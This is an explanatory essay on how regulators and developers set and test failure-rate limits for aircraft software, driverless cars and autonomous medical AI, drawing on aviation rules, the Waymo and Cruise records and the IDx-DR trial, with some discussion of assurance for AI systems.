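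The figure of one in a billion comes from British regulators who worked on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted the new aircraft's systems to cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking this by adding up the probability of every possible catastrophe proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each an equal share, one per billion hours.

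This is a fixed budget of harm, like the one in the formula for the permitted failure rate, but the regulators divided it among functions instead of runs. The FAA adopted numerical probabilities in 1982 because designers kept adding safety-critical systems, and it didn't want the additions to make catastrophic accidents more likely. The scheme prevents that only if an aircraft has no more than the assumed 100 conditions. An aircraft with 300, each at its limit, would have three times the budgeted risk. The FAA has still kept the Concorde figures, on the grounds that aircraft designed under them have been acceptably safe in service.

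Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a system that just meets the limit has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure. The one-in-a-billion limit is not extravagant, because a fleet of that size flies roughly 100 million hours and would be expected to have about ten catastrophes if all 100 conditions were exactly at their limits.

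Besides setting a numerical target, the FAA requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Because a catastrophe must then take at least two failures, engineers can multiply rates they can measure to show that it will happen no more than once in a billion hours, without testing for a billion hours. In one of the FAA's examples, a catastrophe happens only if a main component fails while its backup is already broken and nobody has noticed. If inspections ensure that the backup is in that state no more than a thousandth of the time, and the main component fails no more than once in a million hours, the catastrophe rate is at most one in a billion hours.

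To account for common-cause failures, the FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If two flight computers have the same bug, their failures therefore count as one, and the ban on single failures applies.

IEC 61508 has a similar ladder in its four safety integrity levels. Ladkin and Littlewood give these upper limits:

| Safety integrity level | Functions that act on demand | Functions that run continuously |
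|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 failure in 10 demands | 1 failure in 100,000 hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million hours |

The columns differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year, so they agree for a function that has to act about once a year. Even level 4 is ten times looser than the aviation limit for catastrophes. Aircraft makers base their limits on how bad the outcome would be, while engineers who use IEC 61508 base theirs on how much a function has to reduce a risk, given the other protections. That is why the reactor software with a simple backup could have such a loose limit.

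### Testing software to one in a billion

Software fails when an input reaches a fault that was there from the start, not because it wears out. Since inputs arrive more or less at random, failure still has a probability. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to measure a very small probability of failure. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or one failure in 10 billion hours on average. The expected wait for the first failure is 1,141,550 years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

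Their limit is ten times stricter than the FAA's. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets even the FAA's limit would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one copy of the system.

The exception is a system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. Flight control is hard to test because it processes ten or more inputs a second, so the probability that any one input causes a failure must be no more than about 3 in a million billion. If a system received one input a day and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure would fall to about 16 months. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because such systems are not usually real-time systems. An AI system that makes one consequential decision a day would be closer to this case, provided that someone could judge each decision in a fraction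 of a second.

Developers normally repair faults as they find them, which makes a program more reliable over time. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this improvement using data on six experimental programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after its sixth. If that trend continued, it would meet the limit after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the equivalent time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

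Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total test time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure less than quadrupled. By the 130th failure, the total test time was about 70 times that estimate. Even if that ratio had stopped rising, supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours would have taken about 70 billion hours of testing, or 8 million years.

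Testing finds the frequent faults first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Repairs can also add new faults, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to become confident that a repair hasn't done so except by running the software for a long time without a failure.

They also considered combining test results with evidence about design and development, and concluded that this helps but not nearly enough. In their view, no method existed for validating such reliability in complex software. Yet they still thought software should have a numerical limit. The aviation limit, as they quote it, excludes software faults, and they call it unreasonable to exempt software wherever engineers treat other risks quantitatively. Ashmore (2014) takes a middle position in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*,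 arguing that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case.

### Rigour in place of a failure rate

The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible. It lets manufacturers rely on development assurance instead, meaning planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the code. The worse the consequences of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work has to be.

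DO-178C, a standard from the industry body RTCA, gives the details for software. It defines five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E, for software that can't affect safety. Stricter levels require the developer to meet more objectives, have someone other than the author do more of the checks, and test the code more thoroughly. At level C, the tests have to execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both ways. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change its outcome by itself. For example, if a program lowers the landing gear when the speed is low and the pilot has pulled the lever, the tests have to show that changing either one alone can change whether the gear is lowered.

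None of this yields a failure rate, and DO-178C doesn't attach one to its levels. Tests can execute every statement in a program that correctly implements a bad requirement. A report by the US National Academies says that even an organisation with the very best process can produce seriously flawed software. Ashmore adds that where a piece of software's reliability could have been measured, a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce the risk.

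The best argument for the process is its record. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that software met its specification. The industry achieved this record with elementary methods, mainly code review, automated code analysis and testing, but it applies them slowly and at great expense.

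This record is impressive evidence, but it can't establish a rate of one in a billion hours either. If the fleet of 1,000 aircraft flew for its full 30 years without a single software accident, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the accident rate was below about 1 in 33 million hours. The record also doesn't show which parts of the process are responsible for it. A regulator who accepts level A software relies on a judgement that this kind of work has produced good software before and will do so again.

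### Independently written programs

If several versions of a program fail independently, combining them could be much more reliable than using any one of them, and developers would only need to test each version for moderate reliability. Suppose three teams each write a version from the same specification, and the aircraft acts on the majority's answer. If each version fails once in a million executions and the program runs once a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that the majority will be wrong with a probability of about 1 in 100 million per hour, assuming independence. Without that assumption, the probability could be anywhere between zero and about 1 in 100, which is up to a million times higher.

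John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities worked separately, using the same specification, to write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all the versions on a million inputs. According to Butler and Finelli, the versions failed on 7 inputs in 10,000 on average. At that rate, if failures were independent, two or more versions would have failed together on at most about 170 of the million inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs and rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

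Programmers who have never met make mistakes in the same places, probably because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Engineers can reasonably expect two computers' physical faults to be unrelated if the computers have separate power supplies and are in separate boxes, but they have no similar way to keep two programmers from misunderstanding the same thing.

The experiment drew criticism, and student programs are far less reliable than flight software. Butler and Finelli report that later experiments by other researchers confirmed the result. They also explain why no experiment could justify assuming independent failures in very reliable software. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and two failed together once in 10 million hours, joint failures would be a thousand times more frequent than independence predicts. Yet testers could run the system for 100 years and would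 probably never see one. They might then conclude that the versions fail independently and overstate the system's reliability.

Separately written versions may still be worth having. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that this diversity makes systems more reliable, but say that how much is very difficult to tell. Diversity probably makes a system considerably safer, but increases confidence in the system by less.

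### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, was the software at the centre of the 737 MAX accidents. Boeing added it because the larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high relative to the oncoming air. When a sensor showed that this angle was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It used one angle sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

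In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees per activation. During development, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It could also activate again after the pilots had countered it. False sensor readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

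The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators that the FAA convened, reported in 2019 that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety and hazard assessments as the design of MCAS changed, and had not adequately reviewed its design assumptions.

The most important of these assumptions concerned the pilots. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major, because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and correct it with the control column and trim controls. Boeing had tested this in a simulator, but without the stick shaker and other alarms that a faulty angle sensor also sets off. A US House committee added in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within four seconds. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator session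 and had judged the result catastrophic.

The classification set the safety requirements. For a major failure condition, the limit is about 1 in 100,000 flight hours, and a single failure is allowed to cause it. Had Boeing classed the activation as catastrophic, the limit would have been 10,000 times stricter, and Boeing could not have justified relying on a single sensor, however reliable. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the guidance in force when Boeing developed the MAX, already told designers to assume that single failures would happen and that they should not prevent continued safe flight and landing.

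MCAS did what its specification required on both flights, so testing it against that specification would have found no failure, even over a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all modern aircraft accidents involving this kind of engineering to an earlier stage, when engineers check that the safety requirements cover all the hazards. They call the MAX crashes a typical but egregious example because nobody had dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a single faulty angle sensor.

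Boeing's assumptions about two terms in the formula for the permitted failure rate, harm and safeguards, were wrong for the aircraft it eventually sold. Greater authority over the stabiliser had raised the harm from a failure, and Boeing assumed that pilots would catch practically every failure. The case is good evidence that a gate has to be reassessed when a system's powers grow, whatever its earlier failure rate. It is weaker evidence for numerical limits themselves, because Boeing had a numerical scheme and misclassified the failure.

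After the crashes, the FAA revised its guidance, partly on instructions from Congress. It now tells manufacturers to verify that pilots will recognise a warning and can be expected to respond in time, and to consider what happens if they respond late or not at all. Manufacturers should also update the hazard assessment as the design develops and check, after any later modification, whether the old safety assessment still applies. But the FAA still considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew error. If specialists conclude that the pilots can recognise the problem and correct it without excessive workload, the analysis may count it as corrected. This amounts to a catch rate of 100%, which is optimistic for any human reviewer.

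### What carries over to AI

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their paper for a conference on safety frameworks for frontier AI, and much of their advice concerns what developers should do before they test anything. They argue that safety is a property of a system in its surroundings, because that is where the harm occurs. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software separately. Engineers start by describing the environment and the system's purpose. They then look for hazards, write safety requirements, and check that the requirements cover the hazards. After that, they specify and build the system, verify it, and assemble the whole argument in an assurance case, a broader term for a safety case.

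This process suits large language models badly. The developer can't list the hazards because it doesn't know everything customers will use the model for. It also can't show that the model meets a specification, even where one exists, because the model learned its behaviour from data and nobody understands it well enough. Developers instead rely on testing the model from the outside, with methods such as random testing and red-teaming (attempts by testers to make the model misbehave), which Bloomfield and Rushby say provide very low confidence. To help identify hazards, they suggest working through representative applications in detail, including everyday ones, since a minor risk can become intolerable when copies of a model repeat it on a vast scale.

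Where evidence about a component is weak, Bloomfield and Rushby propose building something stronger around it, such as a guard, a separate, simpler program that checks what the main system does and stops it from leaving a safe region. Operators of a nuclear reactor don't need to model every event in the core if a protection system shuts the reactor down when temperature, pressure or flow crosses a limit. A hard cap on spending does the same for an AI agent with access to a company's money. Guards work where checking an action is easier than choosing it, which is true of keeping a payment under a limit but probably not of advising a patient. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of such architectures in the corporate and national AI frameworks they examined. The exception they note is a research proposal called "Guaranteed Safe" AI, which combines a model of the world, a formal safety specification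 and a verifier, but they fault it for leaving out explicit hazard analysis.

They also warn that a developer can't get from everyday reliability to one failure in a billion hours by trying harder with the same methods. As the permitted failure rate falls, aviation moves from inspection and ordinary testing to redundancy, separation and much more disciplined development. If the permitted rate for AI systems is to fall by several orders of magnitude, scaling up today's tests won't be enough to show that the systems meet it.

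Aviation regulators face the same difficulty with machine learning in aircraft. Under DO-178C, developers are expected to trace each piece of code to a requirement, but the learned numbers in a neural network don't correspond to individual requirements. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, began with guidance and plans instead of binding rules. EASA's guidance of March 2024 covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and defers more autonomous systems. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation. The FAA's roadmap of July 2024 distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use, and proposes gaining experience with lower-risk applications first.

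## Driverless cars and evidence from the road

Limits for aircraft systems depend on how bad a failure would be, but for driverless cars, regulators and developers usually start from how often human drivers crash. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025), UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, and the European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles both take human driving as the baseline for acceptable risk. Only the EU regulation limits the comparison to the conditions the system is designed to drive in. This is a weakness in the UN regulation, because a car that drives only on quiet streets in good weather should easily be safer than the average driver.

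A human-relative gate permits deployment if the upper confidence bound on the system's failure rate is below the human failure rate for the same work, or below some fraction of it. Driving suits such a gate unusually well because a driverless taxi does almost the same job as the human-driven one it replaces, and governments already count crashes and miles. Drivers range from careful professionals to drunks, so someone still has to choose which of them to compare the system with.

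### The 275-million-mile test

In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they do no worse. They treated each mile as one run of a zero-failure test:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

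Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than that of human drivers would take about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for components, the distance falls to 64 million miles. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

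This is the shortest possible test, but even much safer cars would often fail it. A car with a fifth of the human death rate would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. A test that allowed two deaths would take 578 million miles, and the same car would pass it 87% of the time. Estimating the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a rate close to the human one to within 20%, developers would need to observe about 96 deaths. That would take 8.8 billion miles, which the hundred cars would need 400 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before launch.

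By the end of June 2026, the largest fleet, run by Alphabet's driverless-car company Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the full 275 million. Three months earlier the total was a little over 220 million, according to Waymo (2026), so the fleet probably passed 275 million in July.

It hasn't passed the test, though, because the cars drove these miles in public service, after the decision that the test was meant to inform. The fleet also hasn't been free of deaths, if one counts every fatal crash that involved a Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist died in Tempe, Arizona, after running into a Waymo. Even counting only those two deaths, the test requires 578 million miles, more than twice what the fleet had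 driven by the end of June 2026. Counting these crashes is consistent with the human statistics, which also include crashes in which someone else ran into a careful driver.

Kalra and Paddock's rate counts deaths per mile, which differs from the rate at which vehicles are in fatal crashes. For police-recorded crashes of all kinds in 2022, the US rate was 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since one crash often involves several vehicles. A fleet operator that counts every crash its cars are in should compare its rate with the crashed-vehicle rate for human drivers. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small for one. Outsiders can't calculate crash rates for most other companies because, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) notes, those companies publish little or no mileage.

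A safety researcher raises a different objection to the RAND calculation in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list. Nobody would launch a car without good reasons to think it safe, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to those reasons. Suppose engineers are 90% sure before launch that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and otherwise expect the two rates to be equal. After 76 million miles without a death, they could be 95% sure. But the reduction in test miles is only as justified as the initial 90%, which has to come from other kinds of evidence.

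### What Waymo checks before a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide whether a particular combination of software, vehicle and service is ready.

| Criterion | What it demands |
|---|---|
| System safety | Engineers analyse hazards in the hardware, software and operations, set risk targets, and verify a remedy for each cause that exceeds its target |
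| Cybersecurity | Staff assess how easily attackers could exploit each known weakness and with what effect, and deal with the serious ones |
| Verification and validation | Every written requirement has a measurable test, and staff assess the risk of any requirement that has not passed |
| Collision avoidance | In conflicts that other road users start, the car reaches minimum scores relative to a model of a human driver |
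| Predicted collision risk | Predicted collisions per million miles, at each level of severity, compare acceptably with human rates |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars meet target rates |
| Rules of the road | The car reaches minimum scores in set scenarios and target rates for the most important rules |
| Vulnerable road users | A qualitative review finds adequate behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
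| High severity | Tests cover the foreseeable situations with high potential for injury, and staff track how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Staff resolve every bug in scope, judging each by the worst harm it could plausibly do |
| Risk management | Managers review every risk that remains above "very low", and staff resolve it by a deadline |
| Field safety | Staff monitor cars in service and can suspend all or part of the service |

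Waymo uses two human benchmarks. It compares predicted collision rates with those of actual human drivers, with adjustments to make the comparison fair. For collision avoidance, the benchmark is a simulated driver who is sober and already looking at the hazard. This standard is stricter because real drivers are sometimes impaired or not looking. The 2022 paper *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* describes the collision avoidance test. Engineers run the candidate software through a fixed set of simulated scenarios, record collisions and serious injuries, and compare the totals with acceptance criteria.

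Several of the other criteria concern whether staff have finished a piece of work, much like the development standards for aircraft software. The high-severity criterion resembles Li and colleagues' bound on unseen failures, since if new dangerous situations kept appearing, that would suggest many remain undiscovered.

Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets. They want industry and regulators to agree first on which measures to use. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to decide whether a car is ready. At Waymo, staff set or reconfirm the targets before each evaluation, which at least stops them from choosing targets after seeing the results. The specialist responsible for each method then writes a report, a steering committee makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides.

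The board doesn't combine the results into one number, because Favarò and colleagues consider that impossible at present. No criterion takes precedence, and one failing indicator seldom blocks a release, although single events have done so. This flexibility lets the board consider an unusual bug that crash rates wouldn't reflect, but it also means that a good result on one criterion could excuse a poor one on another. Outsiders can see what Waymo examines, but they can't tell how strict it is or whether it has excused poor results in this way.

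### Growing in stages

The Safety Board decides whether and how to release a system. It can exclude dense fog from the operating envelope, give new software to part of the fleet first, cap the fleet's total mileage, and divide that mileage among cities. A cap limits the harm that an unexpectedly bad release can do. In the formula for the permitted failure rate, the cap keeps N low while the developer is still unsure about p.

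A developer can calculate such caps from the evidence it already has. By the rule of three, if its cars have driven n miles without a given kind of crash, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such crashes is 3/n per mile. At that rate, another m miles would produce an average of 3m/n crashes. A company that wants to keep this pessimistic estimate to at most one crash per stage can increase its total mileage by a third each time, while a company that accepts three can double it. Starting from a million miles, the first company needs 20 stages to reach 275 million miles, and the second needs 9. A crash would raise the bound and shrink the next stage.

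Waymo has grown much faster than this within each new city. According to IIHS, its driverless mileage in San Francisco rose from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024, and in Los Angeles from 140,000 in 2023 to 5.03 million in 2024. The company already had a record in Phoenix, where it drove 74,000 miles in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. It is reasonable to count that record towards a new city to the extent that the streets, weather and other drivers there are similar to those in Phoenix.

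Regulators can add stages of their own. In November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles allowed Waymo to extend its driverless service to more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento, and to use a new vehicle there. Waymo then asked the state's utilities commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

Each stage supplies evidence only about the conditions it included. Favarò and colleagues give the example of two cities where rain stays within the same permitted range but may be much heavier in one. Freeways are a larger gap. Waymo leaves them out of its public crash comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, so the 271 million miles provide little evidence about how quickly it should expand there.

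### The crash record through June 2026

Waymo compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets. The table gives the main results. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions. The intervals are calculated with the exact Poisson method, a standard way to put bounds on a count of rare events, assuming the human rate is known.

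| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

All these crashes count regardless of who caused them. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

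The human figures come from police records of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people never report to the police. Without this last correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavourable to its cars.

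The adjustment for location is more questionable. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, but Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.56. Its cars may cope equally well with hard and easy streets, or the San Francisco benchmark may be too high. Even against the Phoenix benchmark, however, Waymo's overall rate would be 66% lower. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but the method can't adjust for time of day because data on when people drive are lacking.

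Waymo also does well against stricter benchmarks than the average driver, who is commonly said to be too easy to beat. Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If the same share applied to serious-injury crashes, removing the alcohol-related ones from the benchmark would leave 34 expected crashes, and Waymo's reduction would still be 91%. Newer cars don't explain the gap either. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers overall and 90% lower than for drivers of the latest cars.

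Part of Waymo's reduction in injuries probably comes, as some critics suspect, from driving empty cars between passengers, since nobody inside can get hurt. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in crashes that deploy airbags is about the same.

The result for serious injuries is the most fragile because it is based on only three crashes. Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category until it obtains the police report, so the count could rise. Two more crashes would lower the reduction to 91%.

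Waymo did this analysis itself, though it publishes the data and its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. An outside study led by Eric Teoh found that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to a news report on Webull. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher, but Teoh said the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. Independent analysts still depend on Waymo for the mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing only the mix of crash types, so it can cover every company that reports crashes. However, it can't show whether any of them crashes more or less often than people do.

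The evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers is strong, and none of the objections comes close to explaining a gap this large. The evidence about deaths is much weaker. A low average crash rate also doesn't establish that the current software is safe.

### What an update does to old evidence

Waymo's 271 million miles combine many software releases, but a passenger rides with only the latest. Waymo explains that dividing the miles among releases would leave too little data for each. The combined results have been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* reports that Waymo's researchers found an 80% reduction in injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, close to the present 82%. Past updates as a group therefore don't seem to have made the cars much worse.

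A software update matters more when the failure is rarer. In the second quarter of 2026, Waymo's fleet drove about 550,000 miles a day. If all the cars switched to a new release that was as good as its predecessors, about three days of driving would usually be enough to show that its rate of injury crashes was below the human rate. A zero-failure test would take nearly four weeks for serious-injury crashes and more than 16 months for deaths, using the national death rate. Waymo will normally have replaced the release long before those 16 months are over.

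Evidence about the rarest outcomes therefore has to come partly from older releases. Waymo uses old data where it considers the earlier configuration similar enough to the new one, and it simulates how the new software would have behaved in recorded collisions and near misses. It has long required a new readiness decision for each software version, as *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes.

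Simulation can catch an update that handles a known situation worse than before, but not a new fault in a situation nobody thought to simulate. If an update has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that makes the car ten times as deadly as a human driver, that possibility alone adds a tenth of the human death rate to the car's expected death rate. No amount of driving with the old release can reduce this risk. A gradual rollout limits how many people face it while the company monitors the new release.

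### Disengagements and clustered failures

Before Waymo had driven many miles without a human driver, much of the public evidence about its progress came from disengagements, occasions when a test car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 disengagements from California to see whether four companies' rates per mile had fallen between December 2017 and November 2019.

Pan and colleagues estimated that Waymo's disengagement rate fell by 2.1% a month, which would add up to about 40% over two years. If disengagements occurred independently at a rate that changed smoothly, the standard error would be 1.1 percentage points, and a fall nearly twice that size would be weak evidence of improvement. But Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance expected under that assumption. Allowing for this raises the standard error to 1.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from a fall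 of 5% a month to a rise of 1%. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest response is to keep monitoring rather than to report progress.

Clustering can cause this extra variation. A bad software release or a difficult route might produce many disengagements in one month and hardly any in the next, so the events are not independent. Pan and colleagues mention clustered months as one possible explanation, along with changes in the fleet and its routes, and their correction allows for the variation without identifying its cause. In effect, Waymo's 224 disengagements provided only as much information as about 110 independent ones, so the data can't settle whether Waymo improved. The improvements of about 7% a month at Cruise and about 14% a month at Pony AI remained clear after the same correction.

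Clustering weakens zero-failure tests too. If failures always come in pairs, a system exactly at the limit fails on half as many occasions, so it passes a 95% test 22% of the time instead of 5%. Clustering matters much less for Waymo's recent injury record, where doubling the variance would widen the interval for the reduction only slightly, to between 78% and 85%.

Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of crash risk. A cautious test driver may take over when the car would have managed well, and a dangerous manoeuvre that the driver doesn't notice leaves no record. Cruise had one of the clearest improvements in these data, but a single crash halted its driverless service four years later.

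### Failures that crash rates miss

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because officials concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the crash.

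A table of crash rates would list this as one serious-injury crash that a human driver started. Cruise's cars had driven roughly 5 million miles without a driver by then. At Waymo's benchmark rate for San Francisco, human drivers would have had about two serious-injury crashes over that distance, so Cruise might have passed a gate based on human crash rates even with this crash included. But an attentive driver who had just run someone over would be very unlikely to drive off with the person still under the car. Every car in the fleet also had the same defect, and Cruise recalled all 950 to correct it. One crash can therefore justify stopping a fleet if it shows how every car would behave in the same situation.

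Some dangerous failures don't appear in crash data. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The Austin school district had counted about 20 such violations since the start of the school year, and said five of them happened after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem. The cars hit no children in these incidents, so Waymo's crash rate stayed the same and would have reflected the problem only after a child was hurt.

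Webull quotes Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, as saying that crash data can miss unsafe behaviour that doesn't end in a collision. Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete.

Waymo's release criteria include target rates for traffic violations and obstruction. The company publishes neither the targets nor its results, so outsiders can't tell whether the school-bus problem was missed because the target was too loose, the tests didn't represent real streets, or nobody had set a target for stopped buses. They also can't calculate a failure rate from the violations without knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered.

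## Medical AI that acts without a clinician

Two gates for medical AI are more public than Waymo's, so outsiders can check their requirements and the limits of the evidence. One is the clinical trial of IDx-DR, in which the device had to beat pass marks set in advance for detecting eye disease. The other is a Utah programme in which physicians check an AI system's first prescription renewals and then gradually reduce their oversight.

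### The IDx-DR trial

Medical societies recommend a yearly eye exam for people with diabetes, which can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. IDx-DR analyses photographs of the retina in a primary care clinic and reports whether the patient has more than mild disease, without a physician interpreting the images. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, it was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty.

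*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinal disease at primary care clinics. Certified photographers took retinal scans and wider photographs than those the AI system used, and a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them. The system's answer counted as correct if it matched the centre's. Participants counted as having diabetic retinal disease if either eye reached level 35 on a standard severity scale or had diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.

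| Measure | Bar | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of people with the disease whom the device flags) | above 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity (share of people without it whom the device clears) | above 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The device could use the images of 96.1% of participants, so only about 4% got no result.

Researchers need to set the passing score before they see the results, because afterward they can always choose one that the system meets. A system with a sensitivity of 87.2% would pass if the minimum were 85% but fail if it were 90%. They also need to define the disease in advance, since moving the severity threshold would reclassify borderline patients and could turn some misses into correct answers.

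The device's observed results exceeded its bars, as Abràmoff and colleagues report. But the confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%, so the trial doesn't establish with 95% confidence that the true sensitivity is above 85%. A gate that required the lower confidence bound to exceed the bar would have passed the device on specificity and failed it on sensitivity. The interval is this wide because only 198 participants had the disease. For the whole interval to be above 85% with the same observed sensitivity, the trial would have needed about 900 people with the disease, or roughly 3,800 participants in total.

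### Why 85% may be enough

Among 1,000 patients like those in the trial, 238 would have the disease. The device would miss about 30 of them and refer about 71 healthy patients unnecessarily, both very high failure rates by aviation standards.

The best defence of such a bar is that many patients otherwise get no exam. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* says that systematic screening prevents 95% of vision loss, but ophthalmologists are scarce, patients skip appointments and physicians fail to refer them. A perfect specialist who saw half of a clinic's patients would find half of the disease, while IDx-DR would find 87% if every patient used it. If perfect specialists saw more than 87% of patients, replacing them with the device would reduce detection.

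Yearly screening also gives the device another chance to detect disease it missed. If results were independent from year to year, it would miss the same patient twice in a row 1.6% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because whatever made the disease hard to see the first time may still be there. The sensitivity threshold also counts all misses equally, whether the disease has barely reached level 35 or already threatens the patient's sight. A severity scheme like aviation's would set a stricter limit on missing sight-threatening disease, and testing a device against that limit would take a much larger trial.

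### IDx-DR and similar devices in use

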